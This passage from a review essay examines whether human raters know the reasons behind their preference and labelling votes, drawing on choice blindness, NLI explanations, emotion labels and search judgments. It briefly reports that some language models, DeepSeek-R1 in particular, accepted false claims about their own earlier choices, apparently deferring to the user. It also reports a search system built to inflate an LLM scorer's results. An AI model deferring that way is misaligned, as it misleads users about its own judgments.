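Fifty raters is a small sample, and all 18 objections came from 11 of them. Wu calculated the 95% confidence interval for the share of swaps that passed without objection (86% to 94%) as if the 200 trials were independent, although each rater contributed four. If objections had occurred at random, about 34 raters would have made none, but 39 made none. The interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

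The answers were also short, at 50 to 500 characters, and Wu excluded only pairs with nearly identical wording. Raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Many pairs may have been similar in quality, and a swap between two similar, mediocre answers is easier to overlook than one between a numbered list and a block of text.

The classification also has a weakness. Four language models sorted the comments without knowing which raters had objected, and a manual check of all 200 changed three of the results. Three more models then rechecked the comments that seemed to match the shown answer, and 13 of these changed category. If all 13 left it, the category had started with 55 comments, nearly a quarter of them misclassified. Wu doesn't describe a similar recheck for comments that matched the original answer, so the figure of 69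 is less certain.

### Failing to notice and failing to object

A rater may notice a swap and say nothing. In Wu's study, nine raters who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Together with the 11 who objected, they made up 40% of the sample.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how common this is. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and in the second, 23 chose between black-and-white faces. Each person experienced eight swaps and looked at the picture for five seconds before explaining the choice. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked people to identify the swapped pairs.

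| Choice between | Objected at the time | Objected or identified the swap later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, with the card trick | 13% | at most 26% |
| Colour photographs on a computer | 56% | 92% |
| Faces on a computer | 60% | 72% |
| AI answers | 9% | not reported |

People later identified 135 (66%) of the 206 swaps they had let pass. The figure was higher for photographs (83%) than for faces (29%). Some of these identifications may have been guesses, since people also wrongly picked out 3% of the unswapped photographs and 9% of the unswapped faces. In other cases, people may have worked out afterwards that they would never have chosen a particular picture.

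The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not the person objected. This is good evidence that people reacted to many swaps they did not mention, though the widening alone can't show that they knew what was wrong.

Most people who objected to only some of the swaps said they had at first suspected they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Those eight were not confabulating, since they knew the picture wasn't their choice. Some of Wu's raters may have done the same, so the 42 comments that matched the shown answer may not all reflect sincere mistakes.

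These results may not carry over directly to Wu's raters, who worked online and saw fewer swaps. Detection also depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but 18% between sad ones. Grassi and colleagues found that people were less likely to object when they had been unsure of their choice.

Polite silence is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between the same faces a second time. They picked their original choice again in 93% of ordinary pairs but only 56% of swapped pairs. Someone who had only been too polite to object would have had little reason to change their choice. Perhaps some people had only a weak preference at first, and came to like the other face after explaining why they had supposedly chosen it.

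Wu argues that the difference between not noticing and not objecting doesn't matter for training, because annotation platforms record only votes. But the swap came after the vote, so the rater had already voted as they intended. The difference matters more to a developer who wants to use the written reasons, because a rater who noticed the swap but said nothing still knows which answer they preferred and may know why.

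False reasons could do real damage if a developer used them to create extra labels, as in Peng and colleagues' method. Wu found that reversing 10% of the labels in a reward model's training data lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitored accuracy alone might miss the problem.

The same ambiguity arises with language models. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then calmly told them they had preferred the other one. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models could check the claim because their original choices and reasoning were still in the conversation. When Wu kept the choice but left out the reasoning, one model, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to 52%. It could still read its own choice, so it may have been deferring to the user.

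### Preferences formed when someone asks

Raters may accept a swap more easily when they had no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often lack one. They distinguish non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion, from constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

Their evidence comes from two datasets of scores out of 100, PRISM, in which people scored AI answers, and PluriHarms, in which they scored how harmful requests were. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median annotator's rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figures differ so much because the rate depends on which pairs the researchers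 count. In a wider pool of about 44,000 similar pairs, it was 55%.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers. In the rest, the annotator may have preferred one answer. The PluriHarms figures come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was more harmful by the researchers' criteria. On the other three pairs, which asked for the same thing in different words, annotators' scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

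Some individual cases are still striking. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harmfulness score of 100 and gave a reworded version 0.

Of 44 cases in which someone had given very different scores to exactly the same answer, Ghafouri and colleagues judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% to be constructed preferences. They relied heavily on the content, classifying every inconsistent score for a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude because they could see no basis for a preference. Carelessness could produce the same scores, although the researchers say that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

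In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so the inconsistencies did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

A rater's scores can change while her choice stays the same. If Dana gave A 80 points and B 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Tuesday, both scores would have fallen by 20 points, but she would have picked A both days. People choosing homes could also accurately report the weights they gave to different features over 100 choices, which suggests that their preferences were fairly stable.

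If Dana had no preference between two answers and clicked one at random, her choice had no reason for her or anyone else to find. If she constructed a preference on the spot, she may know exactly why she chose A, but her reason might not apply the next day. A developer could record that reason accurately and still be wrong to train a model on her vote as if it showed a lasting preference.

### What a record of reading can show

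A record of what a rater read gives evidence about the choice that doesn't depend on the rater's explanation. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents PreferRead, a dataset of such records for 1,000 comparisons, with three raters for each. Raters moved the mouse over blurred text to reveal the words, so the computer could log what they read and for how long.

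Raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. When they re-read, they usually finished on the answer they chose, perhaps to confirm a decision they had already made. They also skipped more words in rejected answers (about 22 on average, against 16 in chosen answers), mostly towards the end.

The records contain clues about how settled a preference was. Raters who moved back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree with other raters, which may be a sign of indecision. Raters who re-read a section were more likely to agree with others. But the differences were small, and two raters can disagree even when both are certain.

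A reading record is most useful for ruling out a reason. The warning about the dryer is in the last line of answer A, which is the part raters are most likely to skip. If Dana's mouse never reached that line before she voted, the warning can't have influenced her, whatever she wrote afterwards. If she read it, her explanation is possible but not confirmed. The record can't rule out the numbered steps as a cause, because she could have noticed the layout without reading a word.

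PreferRead's raters also chose a reason from a short list, with options such as "more accurate" and "more concise". De Langis and colleagues tested whether raters who gave the same reason agreed more often, and the result narrowly missed significance. They did not test whether the reasons fitted what the raters had read. The listed reasons are too broad for a strict test of this, since a rater can judge an answer more concise without finishing it.

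The blurred text makes reading slower and less natural, but ordinary mouse movements are not always a good substitute. According to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), the mouse follows the eyes closely when people read medium and long answers, which require scrolling, but only weakly when the answers are short. Eye-tracking avoids this problem but requires special equipment. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people and found that they read preferred and rejected answers differently.

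Reading records could also help explain Wu's results. In an early choice blindness experiment with 18 people, Johansson and colleagues used eye-tracking to confirm that participants looked at the faces both before choosing and while giving their reasons. Wu reports no similar check. If the raters whose comments matched their original answer never read the answer on the explanation page, they were writing from memory and had no chance to notice the swap. If they read it carefully and still described their original answer, they are more likely to have noticed the swap and not reported it.

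## Explaining your own label and explaining someone else's

Researchers give some annotators a label to explain, so these annotators know, unlike people in choice blindness experiments, that they are explaining someone else's choice. Other annotators explain labels they have just chosen themselves. Researchers have collected both kinds of explanation for natural language inference, a task in which people read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide how the second relates to the first.

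There are three possible labels. If the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick," the hypothesis that the adult is holding something must be true (entailment), the hypothesis that the adult is empty-handed must be false (contradiction), and the hypothesis that the adult is outdoors could be either (neutral). Choosing a label depends less on taste than choosing between two answers about wine stains, but a label, like a vote, doesn't include the reason for it.

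### Explaining a label that someone else chose

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added explanations to a large existing dataset of sentence pairs. They showed 6,325 online workers sentence pairs with their labels, and asked them to highlight the important words and explain why each label was right. Other people had chosen the labels, so the workers were explaining them as observers.

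In one example, the premise is that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. The label is entailment, and the worker wrote, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." A worker who thought a man could lean over a truck without touching it would still have had to defend the entailment label.

The label also affected what workers could highlight. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, and for contradictions they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence. A model given only the explanations identified the label 97% of the time. This shows that the explanations fitted their labels, as we would expect from people who knew the label before writing, but it isn't evidence of how anyone had chosen the label.

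### Explaining your own label

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, had annotators explain their own labels. Their dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations for 122 sentence pairs, with at least ten for each pair. The 48 annotators could choose more than one label and had to explain each one.

An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023), calls an explanation ecologically valid if the person who wrote it also chose the label. The term describes who wrote the explanation and doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Dana's comment about the dryer is ecologically valid even if the numbered steps actually swayed her.

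In one LiveNLI item, the premise is that the speaker gets sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction for different reasons. One pointed out that the speaker was complaining about winter, not summer. The other inferred that someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive. A third chose neutral, because the same person might also complain about the summer heat. An observer who knew only that an annotator had chosen contradiction could not tell which of the first two reasons that annotator had. Jiang and colleagues found such differences behind the same label in 16 of the 122 items (13%).

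Knowing which words an annotator considered important doesn't always help explain their label. In another item, the premise mentions a metaphor and the hypothesis a simile. Three annotators highlighted only those two words but chose three different labels, because they disagreed about whether a metaphor is a kind of simile.

LiveNLI also allows a rough comparison between observers and choosers. In 2022, Jiang and de Marneffe studied 110 of these items as linguists and proposed reasons why people might disagree about each one. One of the researchers later sorted the items again using the annotators' own explanations. The overall list of reasons was similar, but the categories assigned to particular items often differed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, was only 0.30.

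The linguists seem to have known what kinds of reasons people have, but not which reasons applied in which cases. For example, the explanations showed that annotators often disagreed because they were judging different parts of the hypothesis. But the researchers had also revised the list of categories in the meantime, which may account for some of the mismatch.

### Judging the explanations a month later

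In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge their own explanations and each other's. The annotators first labelled the same 500 items and wrote a sentence to explain each label they chose, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator read all the explanations without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

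| Label | Explanations | Approved by their author | Approved by at least two of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | 554 | 84% | 81% |
| Neutral | 977 | 94% | 88% |
| Contradiction | 402 | 82% | 74% |
| All | 1,933 | 89% | 83% |

The last two columns are not directly comparable, because one counts a single person's answer and the other requires two out of three. But they show that individual peers approved explanations at a lower rate than authors did. The peers' average approval rate could have been at most 88.55%, just below the authors' 88.57%, if all three peers had approved every explanation that passed and one had approved each one that failed. The true rate was lower because some explanations passed with only two approvals, though these figures don't show by how much.

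Authors may have approved more often because they knew what they had meant by a short sentence, which would be a form of privileged access. They may also have interpreted the item the same way as before, or recognised their own writing and judged it more leniently. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

It also can't show whether the explanations were accurate, because the annotators judged whether each explanation made sense, not whether it was the real reason for the label. In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction and wrote, "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." The annotator later rejected this explanation, presumably after realising that the premise gives only the lowest price, but two of the other three approved it. The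 explanation may well have been the annotator's real reason for the label, even though it was mistaken. Conversely, an explanation that everyone approved could be a justification rather than the real reason.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues separated mistakes from reasonable disagreement by relying on the annotators who wrote the explanations. They count a label as an error if none of these annotators stood by their own explanation for it, which was true of 129 of the 878 different labels the items had received. The contradiction label for the newspaper item is one of them, despite two approvals from peers.

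*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these judgments and found that approval depended much more on who was judging than on who wrote the explanation. In their model, a typical judge approves a typical explanation about 90% of the time, while a judge who is stricter by one standard deviation approves it about 76% of the time. These estimates are rough because there were only four judges.

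Some annotators also approved particular colleagues' explanations more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that some people interpret sentences in similar ways. But the 16 pairings of writer and judge in their model include the four in which people judged their own work, so part of the effect may come from people approving their own explanations.

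They also found that annotators were less likely to reject their own explanations when an item was ambiguous. For a typical annotator, the estimated rejection rate fell from about 8% to 6%. People may therefore stand by their reasons on the very items where others disagree with them.

### The same label for different kinds of reason

*LiTEx* (2025) introduced eight categories for explanations of these labels. Six cover reasons based on the text, such as a synonym, a change in sentence structure or information that the premise doesn't mention. The other two cover reasons based on knowledge of the world, either plain facts or customs and likely causes. Two people who sorted the same 201 explanations agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86.

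The researchers applied the system to 1,002 items from e-SNLI, each with three explanations of a single given label. In 61% of the items, the explanations fell into more than one category. Observers justifying the same label therefore often give different kinds of reason, and there may be no single right answer. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Agree, Disagree, Explain* that the given label was the majority's choice and that the people in the majority may have had different reasons.

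Hong and colleagues then sorted the explanations in LiveNLI and VariErr, where people had explained their own labels. They compared four annotators from each dataset. Even when all four had chosen the same label, pairs of them gave the same category of reason only 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI.

These figures may overstate how often people had the same reason, since two people can both rely on world knowledge but have different facts in mind. But they may also miss some overlap between people who gave several reasons, because each explanation could go into only one category.

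One item in both datasets concerns an author who began with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Three of the four LiveNLI annotators chose contradiction. Two argued that the hunches were probably realistic, one because the author was likely to know the subject and the other because the author had given evidence. The third wrote only that the text did not describe the hunches as unrealistic. Like the third, the fourth annotator pointed to missing information, but chose neutral. In general, people who gave the same category of reason were likely to agree on the label, but the reverse was true less often.

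Individual annotators also habitually gave different kinds of reasons. One LiveNLI annotator relied on customs and likely causes in 54% of explanations, compared with 20% and 16% for two of the others. An observer who had read someone's earlier explanations could therefore guess the next one better than an observer who knew only the label.

### Predicting the spread of labels

Explanations take people a long time to write, so researchers have tried having language models write them. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether model-written explanations could replace human ones for predicting how a large group would label an item. They used 341 items from VariErr that 100 other people had labelled for an earlier dataset, ChaosNLI. They gave a language model each pair of sentences, usually with some labels and explanations, and had it assign a probability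 to each of the three labels.

They scored the predictions by KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q).

Here p is the share of people who chose a label, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum covers all three labels. A perfect prediction scores 0. Suppose 60 people choose entailment, 30 neutral and 10 contradiction. A prediction of 50%, 30% and 20% scores 0.04, and one of 30%, 40% and 30% scores 0.22.

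| What the model read | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sentences only | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| VariErr labels with the annotators' own explanations | 0.238 | 0.187 |
| The same labels with model-written explanations | 0.234 | 0.192 |
| One model-written explanation for each possible label, without human labels | 0.295 | 0.252 |

Once the model had the human labels, it made almost no difference to its predictions whether the annotators had written the explanations themselves. The explanations still had to be relevant to the sentences, because predictions became much worse when the researchers substituted explanations of the same label from unrelated items.

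In a smaller test with 100 items, a person checked the model-written explanations for accuracy and relevance. The explanations they rejected worked as well as those they approved, so an explanation can evidently help predict labels even if a human reader would reject it. The researchers suggest that the rejected explanations may have been more varied.

Success on this test is therefore not evidence that a model has found anyone's reason. In Dana's case, a model might correctly predict that 70 out of 100 raters would prefer answer A and explain that people like short answers. The prediction would be just as accurate if all 70 had chosen A for its numbered steps.

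Models can also explain labels that hardly anyone would choose. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four models to explain every label they could reasonably justify for the VariErr items. The models explained an average of 2.87 to 3 of the three possible labels per item, compared with 1.76 for the human annotators. After the researchers discarded the explanations that the models themselves had scored low, the spread of the remaining labels was generally closer to that in ChaosNLI. A model's ability to produce a plausible reason for a label is therefore weak evidence that a person had that reason.

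Models also don't reliably produce the full range of human explanations. *LiTEx* gave GPT-4o the sentences and the label, asked for several explanations, and plotted them with the three human ones on a two-dimensional map of meaning. All three human explanations fell within the area covered by the model's in only 1.9% of items, or 10.7% when the model also had the list of categories. The measure is crude because a two-dimensional map distorts differences in meaning. The human explanations also came from e-SNLI, so the test compared one set of observers with another.

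### Recovering one person's explanation

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, came closer to testing whether a model can recover an individual's reasons. They tried to make small language models imitate each of the four VariErr annotators, either by showing them examples of the annotator's work or by training them on it. The models then labelled new items and explained the labels as that annotator might. A separate model compared each imitation with the four annotators' real responses to the same item and picked the closest match.

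It picked the right annotator between 24% and 33% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 25% by chance. In a second dataset, in which people scored how closely two texts matched in meaning, the best result was 56%.

The low scores for VariErr are partly due to the test. For the item about hunches, three of the four annotators wrote almost the same thing, so even a perfect imitation of one could easily be mistaken for another. A correct match also doesn't prove that the imitation contained the right reason, since the label or the writing style could have revealed who the annotator was.

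The annotators were much easier to tell apart over many items. A statistical classifier identified which of the four had written a single human response 57% of the time, rising to 96% when it was given the average of 50 responses by the same person. It also matched groups of imitations by the best-trained models to the right annotator with high confidence. These models had learned how each annotator usually labelled and explained items, but they seldom produced an explanation for a particular item that was recognisably that annotator's.

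## Authors and onlookers: emotion labels and search results

Observers may do better when they only have to identify what someone felt or preferred, not why. Feelings and preferences are also easier to score than reasons, because everyone can choose from the same short list. In most of the studies below, the person who wrote a post or ran a search provides the label that counts as correct, and observers try to reproduce it.

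### Reading emotions in social media posts

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people in the United States submit 729 of their own social media posts and label each with every emotion it expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six human observers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the post's author's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed from the author in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled every post.

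One of the measures the researchers used was Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose authors mark joy in 20 of 100 posts, an observer marks it in 30, and both mark 12 of the same posts. The observer agrees with the authors about those 12 and about the 62 posts that nobody marked, so the observed agreement is 74%. An observer who marked 30 posts at random would agree with the authors about 62% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32.

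The other measure, F1, ignores the posts that nobody marked. It combines precision, the share of the observer's labels that match the authors' (12 of 30, or 0.4), with recall, the share of the authors' labels that the observer found (12 of 20, or 0.6):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.48.

Li and colleagues combined each group's answers by majority vote. Kappa for individual emotions ranged from 0 to 0.45. It was relatively high for anger, love and sadness, and lowest for realization, relief and approval. The table shows averages across emotions. For the last column, the researchers merged the 28 labels into seven broad groups, such as joy and anger.

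| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographically similar observers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Demographically dissimilar observers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Similar observers had a small but statistically significant advantage over dissimilar ones, whereas similarity made almost no difference in Morris and colleagues' experiments on homes and films. Scores are still low with seven groups, so observers weren't just confusing closely related emotions such as joy and excitement.

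The models found more of the authors' emotions than people did, but their labels were no more likely to be right. If the models had their average precision and recall on an emotion, they would find 50 of every 100 posts that authors had marked with it and wrongly mark about 82 others. Similar observers would find 29 and wrongly mark about 47.

### Why models found more

Part of the models' lead may come from the voting. When three people vote, an emotion is kept only if at least two of them choose it. On average, individual observers found 39% of an author's labels if they were similar to the author and 35% if they were not, more than the groups found after voting. These figures are averages over observers, so they are only roughly comparable with those in the table. The models agreed with one another more than people did, so they probably lost fewer labels in the voting.

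The format may also have helped. The models had to answer yes or no for each of the 28 labels, while people picked labels from a list. Someone who has already picked joy may not stop to consider optimism.

Third, models may judge posts much as an average reader would. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) reports that GPT-4's interpretations were closer to observers' judgments of other people's emotions than to people's judgments of their own. Such a model could outperform many individual readers, who each have their own quirks, and still miss what only the author knows.

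### What the text leaves out

Observers did best when authors named or clearly signalled the emotion, for example by writing "happy" or "thank you". They often failed when the text contained few clues, as when one author posted "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. Observers also struggled with many Reddit posts, perhaps because they couldn't see the conversation the author was replying to.

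Emotional language could mislead observers too. Authors labelled 6.3% of their posts neutral, including many that seemed emotional to readers, but the models' majority vote was neutral for only 0.1%. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) similarly reports that observers of customer-service conversations often marked desire or gratitude when the participants themselves had not. Words such as "want" and "thank you" may have misled the observers, since a customer may write "thank you" only to be polite.

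### A test of newer models

The models in Li and colleagues' study date from 2023 and 2024. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones in *CAREBench*, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events from people's lives. Each account's author answered five questions about how they saw the event, such as how much it mattered and who was responsible, and chose from ten groups of positive emotions and ten of negative ones. For 500 of the accounts, five observers read the account and answered as they thought the author would.

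| Match with the author | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative emotions, average F1 per story | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Positive emotions, average F1 per story | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
| Positive emotions, F1 for all labels pooled | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.517 |
| Written answers judged consistent | 44.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The human figures for emotions are averages over individual observers, so voting can't explain the models' lead on negative emotions. People's lead on positive emotions disappears when the scoring pools the labels from all the stories.

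Scores were higher than in Li and colleagues' study, but the task was easier. There were fewer categories, and many stories stated the emotion outright because a chatbot that helped people write them had asked how the event left them feeling. In a story about a basketball game, one writer described feeling "upset and frustrated".

The written answers are closer to reasons. One author wrote that a friend's mother had died at 96 after a long illness, and that they felt "OK" and knew how to deal with death. When asked how the situation had helped or hurt them, the author said it hadn't really done either. A human observer answered, "It hurt me as someone who I knew died." Claude answered that the situation "didn't really hurt me personally". Claude's answer fitted what the author had written, while the observer seems to have relied on a general idea about bereavement, much as Nisbett and Wilson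 would expect.

But the models' advantage on these answers is uncertain. Two people judged whether each answer was consistent with the author's for a sample of 100 stories, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.25). When they had to pick the single closest answer, they chose the human observer's 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models' fuller answers were more likely to partly match the author's. Scoring written answers, unlike counting matching emotion labels, requires people to agree first on what counts as a match.

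### Predicting which search result someone preferred

Labelling search results is closer to preference annotation. Search engine developers need to know which results people find useful, but they usually ask hired labellers, who have to guess what the searcher wanted. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) compared such labellers with GPT-4 at Microsoft's Bing.

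The standard for judging labellers was a set of labels from people who had run the searches themselves. Some were Microsoft employees and contractors doing their normal work, and others were members of the public. They tagged results as good, neutral or bad, which gave about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. A labeller was correct about a pair if they gave the preferred result the higher score.

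Thomas and colleagues report accuracy only relative to typical crowd workers. The best crowd workers, who had more training and supervision, scored 19% higher. Employees, mainly scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality, scored 24% higher, and GPT-4 scored 28% higher. If typical workers judged 60% of pairs correctly, for example, GPT-4 would judge about 77% correctly. Without the actual rates, we can't tell how many preferences GPT-4 missed.

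Hiring more labellers would not necessarily have closed the gap. Someone who types the name of a shop may just want to visit its website. If labellers don't realise this, they will all tend to make the same mistake, and a majority vote will repeat it.

GPT-4's results also benefited because the researchers chose the prompt that produced the closest match to the searchers' labels. The choice of prompt can greatly affect agreement. On a public collection of documents, 32 versions of a prompt produced kappas from 0.20 to 0.64, and paraphrases of the best one produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72. The benefit of choosing a good prompt carried over to new documents. In 1,000 random splits of the collection, the version that did best on one half always beat the plainest version on the other.

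The searches also came with descriptions of what the person was looking for, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that labels would be less accurate without them. These descriptions give part of the searcher's reason for preferring one result. An observer who sees only Dana's vote has no such description of what Dana wanted.

### Later tests and challenges

Bing's data are private, but *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (Dewan, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on public data, in which 25 searchers rated the usefulness of pages they had visited. The searchers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.35 with hired labellers' ratings and 0.53 with those of the best model, Llama 3.3 70B. But kappa was almost the same, at 0.17 for the labellers and 0.19 for the model. The model was better at ranking pages than at giving the exact rating.

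The model also had the searchers' ratings of their satisfaction with the search and information about their behaviour, such as how long they spent on a page. It used scoring rules that Dewan and colleagues had developed from other searchers' ratings. When it judged each page separately without these rules, its correlation was only 0.34 and its kappa 0.10. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would beat people who had the same information.

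*UMBRELA* (2024) presents an open-source version of Bing's method and tests it against labels from hired assessors, not real searchers. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) disputes a later claim that this tool could fully replace such assessors. The researchers built a search system to exploit the automatic scoring, and it earned inflated scores without finding better results.

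This suggests that a model's labels may become less reliable once developers start optimising for them, which doesn't contradict the finding at Bing. Thomas and colleagues recognised the risk, and trained assessors at Bing relabelled a sample of the model's output every week.

### When the person's own label counts as the truth

If the author's label is correct by definition, every disagreement counts as the observer's mistake. Li and colleagues checked the authors' labels and judged that the post could not reasonably justify 9.2% of them. They kept these labels because nobody can verify from outside what an author felt. Most of these labels were on posts where observers did badly, so some of the observers' apparent errors may be due to careless authors.

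Authors may also have judged their posts partly as readers. They labelled posts that were between a day and a year old, and were asked what each post expressed, not what they had felt while writing it. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) provides some evidence that this matters. In one set of recordings, speakers rated their emotions right after speaking. Agreement between their ratings of how positive or negative they felt and observers' ratings was 0.35, where 1 is perfect. In another set, speakers rated their emotions after watching themselves on video, and agreement was 0.78. The second set used acted conversations, which may also have made the emotions easier to read. But if looking back makes people judge themselves more as observers do, Li and colleagues' results may overstate how well observers can tell what authors felt at the time.

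For search results, some independent evidence suggests that the searcher's judgment deserves more trust. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, collected 23,530 searches that paid assessors had made for their own purposes. In five experiments, they took some of these searches and made two lists of results for each, one designed to be better on average. For example, one list might be Google's top ten, and the other the same ten with some good results moved down. The person who had made the search and five other assessors then chose between the lists, with nothing to show whose search it was.

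In all five experiments, the original searchers preferred the better list more strongly than the other assessors did. They may have recognised results they had seen before, but one experiment avoided this by using lower-ranked results in both lists, and the searchers still did better than the other assessors. The experiments relied on Google's ranking to determine which list was better. That ranking may be wrong about a particular search, but it allowed the experiments to test searchers' judgments against something other than their own word.

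This is a good reason to trust Dana about which answer she prefers, but it is not evidence that she knows why.

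## Machine guesses at raters' reasons, checked against what raters wrote

Most preference datasets contain thousands of votes but no reasons for them. Researchers can rarely go back to the raters, so they have used language models and statistics to infer reasons from the answers and votes. Like Dana's colleague, they are explaining someone else's choices from the outside, but these methods let them analyze far more votes than a colleague could.

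### Writing principles to fit the votes

In Constitutional AI, a way of training language models, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process. They start from the votes and look for the constitution that best reproduces them. If p_o stands for the original votes and p_M(c) for the votes that a model M casts when it follows constitution c, the aim is to find the c that maximises

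agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c.

Agreement here is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of votes match. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair of answers, learns which one the rater preferred, and proposes principles that would explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The method groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
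4. A model applies each remaining principle to many pairs, recording whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant.
5. The method discards principles that don't help to reproduce the votes or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of votes they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top n.

For Dana's vote, the first step might produce principles favouring numbered steps, safety warnings and short answers. Across her 100 other votes, these would score 88 − 12 = 76, 52 − 48 = 4 and 49 − 51 = −2. The principle favouring numbered steps would score far higher than the other two, so the method would do better than both Dana and her colleague.

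Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on invented votes that followed known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The principles it produced often closely matched the rules. The rules behind real votes aren't known, so the researchers checked whether a model that followed the constitution could predict votes it hadn't seen. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. A model without a constitution already agreed with most of these votes, which left little room for improvement, so the researchers also reversed all the votes. A model with a constitution then agreed with 61% of the reversed votes, compared with 34% for the model without one.

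This shows that the principles carry information about the votes. But the method also produced principles to explain the reversed votes, which nobody had cast, much as people in choice blindness experiments explain choices they didn't make.

The method can also reveal influences that raters might not mention. A preference for numbered lists, where relevant, correctly predicted 73% of the votes in AlpacaEval, 72% in PRISM and 62% in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. A principle favouring "overly lengthy" answers predicted between 52% and 58%, though hardly any rater would give that as a reason. Findeis and colleagues think that raters probably didn't consciously follow such principles, and they say that a constitution can't be taken as a reconstruction of anyone's true reasoning. Their software displays a warning about this whenever it generates a constitution.

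### Learning how the answers differ

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first find how the answers in a dataset tend to differ, and only then look at which differences predict votes.

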